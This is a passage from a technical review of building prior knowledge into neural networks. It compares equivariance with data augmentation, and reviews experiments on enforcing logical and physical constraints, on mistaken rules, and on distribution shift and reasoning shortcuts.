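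In one experiment, every network had the same computing budget, but the amount of distinct training data varied by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant network was far more accurate than the plain transformer. Training the transformer on randomly transformed copies (augmentation) closed this gap, provided it went through the data thousands of times. When there was enough data to use each example only once, the equivariant network was ahead and augmentation made no difference, presumably because each new scene already came in an unfamiliar orientation and rotating it only produced another.

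The second experiment supplied practically unlimited data and varied the computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best achievable errors were

$$L_{plain} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{equivariant} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

The equivariant network's error was about half the transformer's throughout this range. By these formulas, the transformer needs about 12 times as much computation to match an equivariant network trained with 10¹⁸ operations. But the operation counts are idealised. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and actual training times differed by up to a factor of ten between networks with equal counts, which could cancel most of its advantage.

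The transformer has a slightly larger exponent, so if both formulas held indefinitely, it would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. The margins of error for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the experiment can't show whether the curves ever cross.

Both networks had some built-in knowledge. They ignored the order in which the surfaces of the objects were listed, and they moved each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that substantially improved accuracy in early tests. The experiment therefore tests what rotational and related symmetries add to these constraints.

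In smaller experiments, networks trained with augmentation still did worse than equivariant ones. *GC-LIF* (2026) reports tests on five small-image datasets, with images in all four quarter-turn orientations. An equivariant network trained only on unrotated images had a higher average accuracy on every dataset than an ordinary convolutional network trained on rotated ones, although on two of them the difference was within the uncertainty. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), which studies how molecules align in liquid crystals, also found that augmented networks did worse than equivariant ones with roughly as many weights.

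*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) shows that such a gap can come from the prediction step. Its equivariant model in effect averages its predictions over n rotated copies of the input. An ordinary model trained on rotated copies failed to reach the target accuracy when n was above 3. When it also averaged its predictions in the same way, it matched the equivariant model exactly in all 245 pairs of runs. This result doesn't extend to networks like NequIP, whose internal layers are equivariant.

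### Force fields trained on millions of molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in knowledge grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million examples from Open Molecules 2025, a large collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Network | Rotational symmetry | Exponent γ | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
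|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Not built in | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed directional features | 0.40 | 60% |

Halving the error takes about 130 times as much computation for the unconstrained network, but less than six times as much for eSEN. The gap also widened when measured in training hours, which accounts for the slower equivariant calculations.

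Augmentation did not raise the exponent above 0.14. When the unconstrained network went through 1% of the data 100 times, it overfitted, and training on rotated copies brought the exponent back to 0.14. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also added a loss on five rotated copies of each example, which helped the network use its data slightly better, but training took six times the computation and the exponent stayed the same. Averaging predictions over rotated inputs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

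The theorems on symmetry don't predict such a large change in slope, since rotations account for only three of a molecule's many dimensions, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out. How richly a network describes directions seems to matter more than whether it obeys the symmetry. In the table, EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all obey the rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, and EGNN's is only 0.03 higher than that of the network without the symmetry. The NequIP control also fits this explanation.

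The unconstrained baseline may also have been weak. It was a message-passing network, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours, and unlike the equivariant networks, it became less accurate as it got deeper. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not use ordinary transformers because these trained unstably in their tests.

Other groups have trained transformers successfully on the same collection. Kreiman and colleagues gave a billion-parameter transformer only the type and coordinates of each atom, plus overall properties such as charge. It was competitive with eSEN at predicting energies and forces when trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. Its attention weights, which determine how strongly one atom affects its description of another, dropped off at distances of about 6 to 12 ångströms. Designers of physics-based networks usually choose a cut-off in that range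 by hand.

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, tested when built-in knowledge stops helping. Their network could take extra features that encode the angles and distances between atoms. The table shows how much removing both kinds of feature changed the errors.

| Parameters | Training examples | Change in force error | Change in energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
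| 35 million | 4 million | +9% | +20% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +10% | +8% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +9% | +15% |
| 85 million | 102 million | +3% | −4% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of built-in features shrinks or reverses with scale. Their figures support this only for the larger network trained on all the data. For the smaller network, training on 25 times as many examples did not change the benefit for force predictions. Even so, the larger network ran 3.6 times as fast without the features, which may justify a 3% higher force error.

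None of these networks had rotational symmetry built in, but the larger one learned it almost perfectly. When Qu and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it to within about 0.8 degrees on average. On the full data, the larger network's energy error was 24% lower than a medium-sized eSEN's, but eSEN's force error was 9% lower. eSEN's lead on forces had hardly shrunk since the comparison on 4 million examples, where its force error was 10% lower than that of the network without the extra features.

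Qu and colleagues still built some physics into their model. The predicted energy does not depend on the order or absolute position of the atoms, and the energies of distant molecules add up. Most versions also conserve energy by calculating the forces from the energy, because they think conservation is harder to learn than rotational symmetry.

### The cost of exact symmetry

Exact equivariance takes a lot of computation when the predicted quantity varies in a complicated way with direction, as the electron density around an atom does. The network then needs features of high angular order L, which capture finer variation. In *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) explain that the computation required by the standard method grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies it by 64. Designers therefore rarely go beyond L = 4, and instead build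 higher orders from products of lower ones.

That shortcut can fail. Abbott and colleagues trained equivariant networks on one gold structure and tested them on 99 others. When the target had a higher order than the network's features, the network often did no better than predicting zero. Networks of the same size without built-in symmetry learned every order, except the smallest network, which needed a different output layer.

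The unconstrained networks also obeyed the symmetry more closely as they grew from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters. On the most complicated parts of the electron density, the symmetry error fell three- to fourfold. The rest of the error fell almost as much, so the symmetry error was still at least half as large as the rest. Averaging the predictions of N separately trained networks reduces the symmetry error by a factor of √N, so eight networks cut it to about a third but need roughly eight times the compute.

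The remaining symmetry error was small for many practical purposes, and the exceptions were mostly unusual molecules. For one of them, the agreement between the predicted and reference light-scattering spectra ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 (where 1 is perfect), depending on the molecule's orientation. Averaging over all orientations brought the predicted spectrum no closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues conclude that the symmetry error resulted from gaps in the training data, which building exact symmetry into the model would probably not have filled.

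### Why AlphaFold 3 dropped equivariance

AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structure of proteins together with other molecules. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, described a protein by the position and orientation of each amino acid and the angles of its side chains. AlphaFold 3 instead starts with random positions for all atoms and corrects them over many steps. It works directly on the coordinates, without equivariant layers.

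In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) wanted to cover many kinds of chemistry without special cases, but AlphaFold 2's way of describing structures suited amino acids and became complicated for general molecules. They had also found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced its accuracy only modestly. The new design worked without built-in symmetry, so they left it out to keep the architecture simple.

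AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than specialised tools on most kinds of molecular complex, which shows that a leading system doesn't need equivariant layers. It doesn't show that dropping them improved accuracy, because Abramson and colleagues changed much else at the same time and report no equivariant version for comparison. They also introduced the symmetry through training, by randomly rotating and shifting the structures. Some of the training structures were predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2, so AlphaFold 3 may have learned indirectly from the earlier system's built-in knowledge.

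### Sources of the disagreement

Much of the disagreement depends on whether data or computation is scarce. A laboratory that can run only 1,000 quantum-mechanical calculations can still rotate each structure many times, and it knows the correct forces for every copy. If it also has plenty of computing time for training, this augmentation may do nearly as well as an equivariant network. A company with 100 million structures and a fixed amount of computing time gains little from rotated copies, since each one takes the place of a new structure in training. Its choice depends on how efficiently the equivariant network runs on its hardware and how strong the alternative is.

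Augmentation is also unusually easy with rotations. Rotating a list of coordinates takes a few multiplications per atom, and the new label is exact. There is no comparable way to make new labelled examples from the rule that crocodiles are reptiles, or from a law such as energy conservation. The success of augmentation with rotations is therefore weak evidence that large models can do without other kinds of knowledge.

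The benefit of exact symmetry also depends on the task. Atomic forces follow rotational symmetry exactly, while photographs follow their symmetries only roughly, since trees and cars are rarely upside down. On a pixel grid, even equivariant layers can be only approximately symmetric. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured this effect and found that model size, the amount of data or the training method could affect learned equivariance more than the architecture did. An unconstrained network therefore loses less on photographs than on molecules.

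## Experiments that count rule violations

Large unconstrained networks can learn a regular law such as rotational symmetry almost perfectly from data, but they don't necessarily learn every rule, and even rare violations of a safety rule may be unacceptable. To measure compliance, researchers count how many of a network's outputs break known rules, add the rules as a soft or hard constraint, and count again. They also have to measure accuracy, because a model can reach zero violations by giving permitted but useless answers.

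### Road scenes with 243 requirements

The ROAD dataset contains 22 street videos of about eight minutes each. Every object of interest has a box around it and labels from a set of 41, which covers 10 kinds of agent (such as "pedestrian" or "bus"), 19 actions and 12 locations. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 logical requirements that the labels must satisfy.

Of the 243 requirements, 214 state that two labels exclude each other. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the examples that a motorbike can't be a bus and a traffic light can't turn left. Another 27 link one label to others, such as the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The remaining two require every box to have an agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together the requirements permit 4,985,868 of about 2.2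 trillion label combinations, or about one in 440,000.

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote an initial list of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only those consistent with all the human labels in the whole dataset. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car, because some mistaken labels contradicted it. This selection favours hard constraints in the later tests because no label in the test videos can break a rule, whereas future traffic may break the rules a developer writes.

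They then trained six video detectors without the rules and tested them at label thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the share reached 99%. Most broke about two. All six detectors sometimes reported a traffic light that was red and green at once. Higher accuracy did not mean better compliance, as RCGRU was more accurate than C2D but broke more rules.

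These rates probably overstate how often the detectors gave contradictory labels. An output with no labels breaks exactly two requirements, the ones for an agent and a location. Few labels pass a high threshold, which would explain why violations were most common at 0.9 and tended to come in pairs. Omitting a pedestrian's location seems less serious than predicting red and green together, but the violation rate counts them equally.

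### Penalties raised accuracy, and repair ensured compliance

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested penalties from fuzzy logic during training, repair at prediction, and the two together. They measured accuracy with frame mean average precision, which scores how well the detector ranks correct boxes above incorrect ones for each label, then averages the scores over all labels. In the results below, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

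One kind of repair changed as few labels as possible. The weighted kind set a larger penalty for changing a label if the detector was confident about it and usually got that label right. A solver needed only about a thousandth of a second for either kind.

| Method | Average score of six detectors | Score of the best detector | Outputs that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57% | 30.78% | Over 90% |
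| Łukasiewicz penalty | 30.25% | 31.78% | No significant reduction |
| Repair with fewest changes | 29.30% | 30.56% | None |
| Weighted repair | 29.64% | 30.78% | None |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted repair | 30.35% | 31.81% | None |

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the penalty, which did little for compliance. Weighted repair made every output comply with the rules but barely improved accuracy. The accuracy score depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, so a penalty can raise it by improving the ranking even if most outputs still break a rule.

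Repairing outputs with the fewest changes lowered all six detectors' scores by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. This method doesn't account for how reliable each label is, and it may turn an omission into a false report. If a box has no labels, adding "traffic light" satisfies both broken requirements, because a traffic light needs no location. The output then breaks fewer rules, but it may report a traffic light that doesn't exist.

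The gains in accuracy are less certain than the gains in compliance. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three penalties on each of six detectors. The score rose in 11 of the 18 combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one, even though each score is the best from three penalty weights. Their conclusion that the rules can always improve a detector depends on picking the best of nine methods for each detector. They also report no margins of error, so a gain of one point could partly be luck.

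### CCN+ and later tests

Repairing outputs at prediction time leaves the network's training unchanged. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, instead builds the requirements into the output layer and trains the network with that layer in place. The layer applies the rules as steps of inference until the output complies. An earlier version could enforce only rules with at least one positive label, such as "sharks are fish", so it could not handle ROAD-R's 214 exclusions, whereas CCN+ accepts any rule in propositional logic.

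*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for such layers, reports that training with the layer raised the overall ROAD-R score from 28.8% to 30.3%. A related layer raised a precision score for predicting gene functions from 0.225 to 0.241, averaged over eight datasets. Another, for numerical limits such as "the maximum reading is at least the minimum", raised a usefulness score for artificial data tables from 0.430 to 0.458.

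The baseline had no rules in any of the three comparisons. The comparisons show that compliance can be guaranteed without reducing accuracy, but not that the guarantee caused the gain. On ROAD-R, a penalty had achieved a gain of similar size for some detectors without guaranteeing compliance.

CCN+, a trained constraint layer, did less well in an outside test, gaining almost nothing in the random tasks of Buleshnyi and colleagues. As the rules went from two clauses per label to four, its effect on accuracy fell from +1.0 to −1.6 percentage points, with standard errors of about one point, while solver repair helped at every level. At four clauses per label, the plain network broke the rule on 4% of inputs, and the sequence model, which never received the rule, broke it on none. A model can therefore reach zero violations on a test set by learning from examples, though this does not guarantee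 that it will follow the rule on other inputs.

*ROAD-Waymo* (2024) also applied penalties to a newer, larger collection of American street scenes and found that they improved location detection most. Training took about 2.75 times as long because of the many rules.

Violation rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different things. ROAD-R counts individual boxes, while *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* measures the share of video frames without any violation. If each frame has ten boxes and each box independently has a 95% chance of complying, only about 60% of frames are free of violations.

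### Paths that one wrong label can break

In route prediction, a single mistake can make the whole route invalid. The computer-game maps that Ahmed and colleagues used have 144 squares, and the network must mark the squares on the lowest-weight route between two opposite corners. If it labels each square correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it gets the whole map right only 24% of the time. Many of the incorrect routes will have gaps or dead ends.

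A penalty helps a network produce valid routes but doesn't guarantee them, as Xu and colleagues had shown on a smaller grid. On the game maps, Ahmed and colleagues found that a network trained with the semantic loss could still output a broken route. Their hard layer always produced a valid route, and they report that it was also more accurate than the penalties they compared it with.

A two-by-two map shows how a hard constraint can improve accuracy. The route goes from the top left to the bottom right without diagonal steps, so it passes through either the top right or the bottom left. Suppose the network gives these two squares probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 and is certain about the corners where the route starts and ends. Thresholding selects neither the top right nor the bottom left. Three of the four labels are correct whichever route is best, but the output is never a path.

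Conditioning compares only the two valid routes, with probabilities of 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 and 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. It chooses the top right, which is correct 55% of the time if the network's probabilities are right. When it chooses wrongly, only two of the four labels are correct. The average share of correct labels rises only from 75% to about 78%, while the share of correct routes rises from zero to 55%. A study that reported only the accuracy of individual labels would miss most of the benefit.

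The other 45% of routes in this example are valid but wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' layer can also represent dependence between labels, which the standard semantic loss does not, so the hard constraint may be only part of the reason it outperforms the penalties.

### Conservation laws and power grids

A network with numerical outputs almost never satisfies an equation exactly on its own, so the size of the violations matters as well as their rate. In 2021, Beucler and colleagues addressed such violations in networks that imitate physical systems, such as a climate model that must conserve energy and mass. Their method rewrites nonlinear equations as linear ones and enforces these in the network's architecture. For example, a law about total kinetic energy is nonlinear in the objects' speeds but linear in their kinetic energies, so a network can predict the energies and then convert them to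 speeds.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies this method as one that always satisfies its equations without repeated search. But the method handles only equations, and at most as many as the network has outputs. Many practical constraints, such as the maximum load of a power line, are inequalities.

*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* covers both kinds by combining two models. A task network aims for accuracy and satisfies only the equations. The safe network is a simple linear formula whose parameters an optimiser chooses in advance, so that its output satisfies every constraint for every input in a stated range. The final output is

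$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{task} + \alpha\,y_{safe}$$

with the smallest α that removes all violations. Suppose a generator's limit is 100 megawatts, the task network proposes 106 and the safe network 76. The proposal is 6 over the limit and the safe value is 24 under it, so α = 6/(6 + 24) = 0.2, and the output is 0.8 × 106 + 0.2 × 76 = 100.

The main task was to set the output of power stations so that a grid meets demand at the lowest cost, and the second was to choose a portfolio of bonds. A conventional solver calculated the best solution, and the optimality gap is the percentage by which another solution's value differs from that of the best one. DC3, the comparison method, corrects its output in hundreds of small steps.

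| Task | Gap, decision rules | Gap, DC3 | Average violation of limits, DC3 | Time, decision rules | Time, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond portfolio | 2.35% | 29.6% | 0.053 | 2.8 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Grid with 14 nodes | 0.00% | 0.27% | 0.004 | 2.1 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Grid with 30 nodes | 0.00% | 0.72% | 0.014 | 2.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Grid with 57 nodes | 0.21% | 0.04% | 0.026 | 2.2 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Grid with 118 nodes | 1.27% | 1.95% | 0.999 | 2.3 ms | 4.4 ms |
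| Grid with 200 nodes | 0.99% | 18.89% | 0.210 | 2.5 ms | 5.5 ms |

The decision-rule model broke no constraint on any task. DC3 needed more than 300 milliseconds per problem and still exceeded some limits. Its smaller gap on the 57-node grid does not clearly show that it did better, because a plan that ignores a limit can cost less than any permitted plan.

The safe network also broke no constraint when it ran alone, but its gap was 9% to 31% on the grids and 49% on the portfolio. This is the clearest evidence that a network can obey every constraint and still give poor solutions. The accuracy came from the task network, and blending in the safe network worsened results by at most 2.35% on average and by 6.4% in the worst portfolio.

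The network's practical advantage over the solver is smaller than its advantage over DC3. The solver also obeyed every constraint, found the best solution, and was faster on four of the six tasks. The network was about twice as fast on the two largest grids, so it might be useful on larger ones. Its guarantee covers only the stated range of inputs, which for the 200-node grid means demand within 10% of the usual level.

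### Soft and hard limits on the same tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared a heavily weighted penalty with two hard designs, their own CAffNet and the earlier HardNet. CAffNet keeps the network's output if it satisfies all the limits. Otherwise, it takes small groups of limits and calculates, for each group, a point where those limits hold exactly. It discards any point that breaks another limit and outputs the remaining point closest to the original output. A second network learns where on the boundary each point should lie, so training can favour permitted outputs that also do the task well.

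The three tasks were fitting a curve that must stay between bounds, solving optimisation problems, and steering a simulated robot around obstacles. The table gives averages over five runs, and lower values are better in every row.

| Task and measure | Penalty | HardNet | CAffNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve: mean squared error | 0.0045 | 0.0037 | 0.0020 |
| Curve: largest violation | 0.0074 | 0.0033 | 0 |
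| Optimisation: value to minimise | −0.176 | −0.318 | −0.343 |
| Optimisation: equations broken | 100% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Optimisation: time for 1,000 problems | 1.2 ms | 1.8 ms | 1,298 ms |
| Robot: cost of the journey | 438,000 | 451,000 | 862,000 |
| Robot: limits broken | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Robot: time for the test set | 43 ms | 1,159 ms | 1,563 ms |

HardNet broke constraints because its guarantee holds only when there are no more constraints than outputs and the constraints are independent of one another. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks with more constraints than outputs to show CAffNet's advantage, so the tests are not a fair overall comparison of the two methods. They do show that a hard constraint can be broken when the assumptions behind its guarantee don't hold.

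CAffNet obeyed the constraints and also got better results on the optimisation problems, where it nearly matched a conventional solver's value of −0.349. Its improvement on the curve is uncertain, because the errors varied more between runs than between methods. On the robot task, its cost roughly doubled. The cost function counts distance from the goal and steering effort but not collisions, so a robot can lower its cost by driving through an obstacle. The penalty and HardNet robots did collide with obstacles, so CAffNet's higher cost is partly due to avoiding them.

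CAffNet's running time is a more general drawback. On the optimisation problems, it was about 20 times as fast as the solver but took 1,100 times as long as the network with a penalty. The number of groups it must check can double with each added limit. A lighter version that checks fewer groups gave the same results in 45% less time.

Two other results show that outputs can obey the rules and still be poor. A transformer version of CAffNet satisfied every constraint in the optimisation task but reached a value of −0.158, worse than the network with the penalty. When Zhao and colleagues trained the robot's network without the hard layer and added it only afterwards, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Ledaguenel and colleagues found that most of the benefit for logical labels came from the prediction step. Training with the layer in place matters more for a robot,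 because each decision affects its later situation and small corrections can add up to a bad journey.

### Mistaken and conflicting rules

All these experiments used constraints that some output could satisfy, and both the decision-rule model and CAffNet assume this for every input. If two limits contradict each other, CAffNet has no permitted output. The decision-rule method can reveal some problems before deployment, because its optimiser calculates the smallest margin by which the safe network stays within the limits. If even the best value of that margin is negative, the formula can't guarantee compliance.

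Contradictory logical rules cause a similar failure in a semantic probabilistic layer. Every output gets a probability of zero, so rescaling the probabilities would mean dividing by zero. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed such rule sets from their benchmark for this reason. Their paper, *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, studies whether language models can translate written requirements into logic, a task in which mistaken rules are a practical concern.

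They distinguish rules that are too permissive from rules that are too strict. One of their example rules is that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Suppose a translation drops the second condition, leaving "if the light is green, move forward". For a scene with a green light and a blocked road, a network gives "green" a probability of 0.9, "clear" 0.2 and "forward" 0.15.

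| Output | Probability | Permitted by the correct rule? | Permitted by the mistaken rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, blocked, don't move | 0.612 | Yes | No |
| Green, blocked, move | 0.108 | Yes | Yes |
| Not green, blocked, don't move | 0.068 | Yes | Yes |

Without the mistaken rule, the network handles the scene correctly. When a hard layer enforces the rule, the most probable output it permits sends the car into the obstacle, yet the violation rate is still zero. If the rule were only a penalty during training, the labelled examples could still outweigh it.

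Rules can also conflict in some scenes and not in others. If the developer adds "if the road is blocked, don't move" to the mistaken rule, the two are consistent overall, because both hold at a red light. But at a green light with a blocked road, no output that satisfies both rules can describe the scene correctly. A hard layer will therefore output the wrong value for either the light or the road, without an error message.

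Bortolotti and colleagues found that language models often wrote rules similar to those of human experts, although the results depended on how detailed the description was. Mistakes in a syntactically valid formula could have little effect on the final predictions. A mistake does no damage if the combinations it wrongly excludes never occur. ROAD-R checked each rule against labelled examples. This can catch a rule that is too strict, if the examples include a case it wrongly forbids, but not one that is too permissive, because correct labels never break such a rule.

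## Experiments that change the test data

A rule that agrees with every labelled example may become more useful when conditions change, or it may become wrong. To find out which, researchers need test data that differ from the training data in a known way. Von Rueden and colleagues controlled this difference directly in the toy experiment that accompanies their 2023 catalogue of measures.

### The distance between knowledge and data

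The task was to sort points on a plane into three classes, each a cloud of 96 points. Von Rueden and colleagues made another set of clouds for the shifted test data and a more compact set for the knowledge. The compact clouds serve as templates, like the official traffic signs in their earlier work. They kept the training data in place and moved the shifted data and the knowledge sideways in steps of 0.25, up to 3.5. For each arrangement they trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, using six training sizes from 10 to 300 points and ten runs each. The informed networks learned from the knowledge either together with the data or before it.

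On familiar test data, the knowledge helped most when it lay close to the training data, and the gain shrank as it moved away. On shifted data, it helped most when it lay far from the training data and close to the shifted data. Both ways of adding the knowledge gave this pattern. Von Rueden and colleagues had conjectured it beforehand, in the form

$$E_{knowledge} - E_{data} \;\propto\; C + d(K,S) - d(T,S)$$

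where the left side is the error of a model based on the knowledge minus the error of a model based on the data, both on shifted data. C is a constant, d(K,S) is the distance from the knowledge to the shifted data, and d(T,S) is the distance from the training data to the shifted data. Suppose the shifted data lie 3 units from the training data. Knowledge that lies 1 unit from the shifted data contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which favours the informed model. Knowledge that lies exactly on the training data contributes 3 − 3 = 0, although this is where it helps most on familiar data. A developer who picks knowledge because it fits the current data may therefore pick the wrong knowledge for later.

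The result is fairly predictable because the knowledge entered the networks as labelled points. Knowledge close to the shifted data is therefore almost the same as a few labelled examples of that data. A developer also can't measure how close the knowledge is to data that nobody has collected yet, so they have to judge from the subject matter whether the knowledge will still hold.

### Three kinds of shift

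That judgement depends on what changes. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Under label shift, some answers become more common and others rarer. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes.

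| Shift | Example | Knowledge likely to stay valid | Knowledge that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | A warmer climate | Physical laws and symmetries that also hold for the new inputs | Rules that people checked only on the old inputs, such as the bird rule once butterflies appear |
| Label | A disease is more common at another hospital | Rules about which labels can occur together | Base rates and decision thresholds |
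| Concept | An ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency | The meaning of concepts such as "red light" | Rules and formulas from the old setting |

Real changes usually mix these kinds. A hospital in another country may have older patients, more cases of a disease and different treatments.

### Familiar quantities in unfamiliar conditions

The most favourable case is a covariate shift in which an expert can convert the new inputs into a quantity whose values are still within the range of the training data. For example, a cubic metre of air can hold about 26 grams of water vapour at 27 °C and about 32 grams at 31 °C. If a network is trained on data from a climate that never got warmer than 27 °C, its training data contain no values above about 26 grams. Air at 31 °C with 90% relative humidity contains about 29 grams, which is outside that range, but a relative humidity of 90% also occurs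 in the training data. The formula for converting water vapour content into relative humidity is prior knowledge, and applying it brings the new input within the training range.

In 2024, Beucler and colleagues applied this idea to networks that represent small-scale processes in climate models, such as cloud formation. They gave the networks relative humidity instead of the amount of water vapour, and a measure of buoyancy instead of temperature. In three atmospheric models, networks with these inputs stayed accurate across a wide range of climates, whereas networks with ordinary inputs tended to extrapolate poorly. The tests compared predictions with stored simulation data, so they don't show how well a climate model would run using such a network. The method also assumes that clouds respond to relative humidity and buoyancy in the same way in a warmer world.

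Longer digit sums are another favourable case, because only the number of digits changes, while their appearance and the rules of addition stay the same. In the experiments with few labels, a digit classifier that DeepProbLog had trained on single-digit sums got 93.4% of two-digit sums right. A network that maps each pair of images directly to one of the 19 possible sums can't handle the longer task, because it has no output for a sum of 30. The classifier's errors still accumulate as the sums get longer. A two-digit sum contains four images, so 93.4% corresponds to about 98.3% accuracy per digit if errors are independent and rarely cancel out. At that rate, the system would get about 90% of three-digit sums and 71% of ten-digit sums right.

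### Medical and business records with few compliant cases

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* tests logical rules on real records. The task is to predict the outcome of a case, such as whether a patient will have complications, from its first few events. The rules concern the order of events, the time between them and facts about the case. One illustrative rule is that patients over 60 who do not receive antibiotics within two hours of surgery will have complications.

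Adding such rules directly to a Logic Tensor Network can do great damage. A network that predicts complications for every patient satisfies the example rule completely and learns nothing from the labels. The two-stage method reduces this risk by giving the labelled data a weight of 0.8 and the rules a weight of 0.2. After five passes through the data, it scores each rule by

$$g = \bar{s}\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

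where s is the truth of the rule for each case in a validation set, s̄ is its average and λ sets the penalty for variation. If λ is 1, a rule with an average truth of 0.8 and a variance of 0.1 scores 0.72. The method drops the rules with low scores and trains for another 50 passes with the rest.

To test robustness, the researchers added cases to the test set that satisfied both the rules and their labels. Among sepsis patients, such cases made up 4% of the training data and 32% of the test data. The table gives F1 scores on these enriched test sets for the version built on a recurrent network. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of a model's detections that are right, and R is recall, the share of true cases it detects. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.64.

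| Records | Compliant cases in training | Plain network | Rules added directly | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients | 4% | 73.3% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 18% | 53.7% | 34.6% | 60.1% |
| Traffic fines | 40% | 76.9% | 42.4% | 77.8% |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 63% | 65.4% | 64.5% | 74.7% |

On an ordinary test set of later cases, the two-stage method gained 5.2 points over the plain network for sepsis, 4.8 and 1.2 for the loans, and 1.3 for the fines. The gains on the enriched test sets were larger in three of the four collections. The researchers conclude that rules help most when compliant examples are scarce, but the evidence is mixed, because the method gained more on the 2017 loans than on the 2012 loans even though the 2017 loans had the highest share of compliant training cases.

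The test also favours the rules, because the added cases were selected to agree with both the rules and the recorded outcomes. The result shows that a network can use correct rules in situations it has rarely seen, but not that the rules would stay correct after an uncontrolled change. The enriched test sets were also not harder in general, since the plain network's F1 was higher on them than on the ordinary test sets for every collection except the 2017 loans.

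The direct method failed more clearly. Adding the rules reduced a Logic Tensor Network's accuracy on the ordinary sepsis test set from 83% to 21%, which is much worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

### New combinations expose wrong concepts

Correct knowledge can also fail under a covariate shift if the network has learned a reasoning shortcut, which becomes visible only when the data or the task changes. MNIST-EvenOdd is a benchmark for this problem. A network learns from the sums of two even or two odd digits, and its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The even pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, in either order. A network could read every 0, 2 and 4 as one higher and every 6 and 8 as one lower:

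| Pair | Correct sum | Sum with the shortcut | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Yes |
| 4 and 8 | 12 | 5 + 7 = 12 | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 | No |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | No |
| 6 and 8 | 14 | 5 + 7 = 12 | No |

All the training sums come out right, but the network would correctly add only 4 of the 17 even pairs missing from the training data, counting each order separately. The wrong sums come from misread digits, since the rules of addition hold for every pair.

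*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) compares how well trained models predict answers with how well they predict the underlying concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd, part of the paper's rsbench suite, DeepProbLog reached an F1 of 0.94 on the sums but only 0.06 on the digits. It used only about 39% of the digit labels, so it was giving the same label to different digits. A Logic Tensor Network scored 0.66 on the sums and 0.05 on the digits.

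To test accuracy under shift in traffic, they used SDD-OIA, a set of artificial street scenes with the same concepts and actions as the dashcam benchmark BDD-OIA. They implemented the emergency ambulance scenario from Marconato and colleagues, which is a concept shift because the same scene now calls for a different action. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

| Model | Actions, original rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
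|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
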